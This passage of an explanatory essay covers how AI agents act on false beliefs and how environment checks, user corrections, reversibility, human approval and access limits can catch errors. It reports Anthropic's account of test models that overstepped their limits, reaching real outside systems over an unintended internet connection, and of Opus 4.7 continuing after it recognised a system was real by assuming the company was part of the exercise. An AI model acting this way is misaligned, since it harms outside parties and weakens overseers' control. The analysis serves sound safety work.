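If C is 1,000 times B, the model should stop once p exceeds about 0.1%. At odds of 500 to 1, p is 0.2%, so the model should stop even though it is almost sure that nothing is real. Anthropic similarly says that Mythos 5 fell short of ideal behaviour in the lengths it went to, whatever it believed. It also thinks a human participant would probably have realised from those lengths that this was no longer just a test.

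Anthropic describes the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. That description fits the internal research model well, since it stopped when it understood the situation. It fits Opus 4.7 less well, because a false belief that the target was simulated can't explain what that model did after it recognised that the system was real. In two runs, Opus 4.7 assumed that the company must be part of the exercise. This resembles the ankle diagnosis, in which a model also changed the details of its hypothesis rather than abandon it.

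The most recent of the three models was the only one to stop, but Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from this. The models faced different scenarios, and the newest one may have seen clearer evidence. What the models believed is also uncertain, because Anthropic inferred it largely from their written reasoning. Anthropic developed the models and wrote the account itself. When it published the account, it was still discussing an independent review with METR, which evaluates AI systems.

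### Confirmation from the environment

An agent can catch a false belief by looking for evidence that would be different if the belief were wrong. The thank-you page in the cartridge example fails this test, because the shop would show it after either kind of purchase. An order number for a one-time purchase of two cartridges would pass.

The program can supply some of this evidence itself. Li and colleagues found that many agents carry out a model's plan without checking it. Before clicking "Place order", a program could check that the button exists and is active, and tell the model if it isn't. The VisGym results suggest that such messages would help, though some models would ignore them.

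Users can also correct an agent. In EgoBench, a simulated customer who had asked for a sweet wine would object if the agent announced a bitter one. Qwen3.6-Plus completed 24.8% of the tasks in ordinary conversation but 8.3% when it received all the instructions at once and had to work alone. Some of this gap may exist because the customer also gave the requirements one at a time, which reduced the planning the model had to do. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better alone, completing 41.6% of the tasks compared with 36.2% in conversation.

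Training can reduce errors. Jin and colleagues trained three small models on about 9,000 examples to describe the screen, relate it to the task, choose an action and check that the action matched their reasoning. On a difficult test of locating items on professional software screens, accuracy rose from 22.6% to 31.3% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 43.8% to 48.8% for UI-TARS-1.5-7B. The training examples included practice at locating items, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the four-step routine.

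### Undoing an action

A correction may come after the agent has already changed something. In ordinary EgoBench conversations, Gemini 3.1 Pro made every required tool call in 47.1% of tasks, but it also left the database in the right state in only 36.2%. In the remaining 10.9%, it must have made extra or repeated changes, or made them in the wrong order. When it worked alone, this happened in 2.2% of tasks. Perhaps the customer's objections led the model to make the right change without reversing the wrong one.

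Whether an action can be reversed matters only if someone notices the error in time. Let e be the probability of an error, d the probability of noticing it in time, u the cost of undoing it and C the cost of leaving it in place. The expected loss is

e · [d · u + (1 − d) · C]

Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of accepting an unwanted subscription that costs $240 a year, and cancelling it takes $5 of someone's time. If the manager notices in time nine times out of ten, the expected loss is $0.57. If the manager notices only one time in ten, it is $4.33, close to the $4.80 expected loss if nobody could cancel. Anthropic discovered its incidents in late July, though the earliest dated from April. Neither of the two organisations it had reached had noticed anything.

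Reversible tasks also allow an agent to try more than once. When Gemini 3 Flash made 16 attempts at each AgentVista task, at least one was right in 51.7% of tasks, compared with 21.1% for a single attempt. When the model had to choose one of its 16 attempts, it was right only 30.6% of the time. An agent can use this method to identify an arena, but if it made 16 attempts to buy cartridges, it could place 16 orders.

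### Human checks and limits on access

An agent can ask a person before taking a step that nobody can undo. The check is worthwhile when it prevents an expected loss greater than the cost of the interruption. If the agent makes an error in 2% of purchases, a reliable check on a $30 order prevents an average loss of at most $0.60, which may be less than a minute of a manager's time is worth. On a $5,000 order, the same check could prevent an average loss of up to $100. The error rate has to be measured on similar purchases, because the agent may be entirely confident even when it has misread the page.

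The person also needs to see evidence besides the agent's account. If the cartridge agent had asked, "Shall I clear this last message and finish?", the manager would probably have agreed. A request that showed the shop's page, with the monthly charge visible, would have given the manager a chance to notice the subscription. Frequent requests could weaken the check, since people who approve dozens of harmless steps may stop reading what they approve. A preselected "Approve" button would add a default effect.

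A limit on what the agent can reach, such as a block on outside connections, works whatever the model believes, if it is in place. Anthropic thinks its models would probably not have gone onto the internet if the prompt had stated clearly which systems were in scope, but a clearer prompt still relies on the model to interpret and follow it. The tests were supposed to have no internet access, but neither Anthropic nor its partner had noticed that the connection was open. Anthropic now says that testing every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the runs as they happened would have helped reveal the problem sooner.
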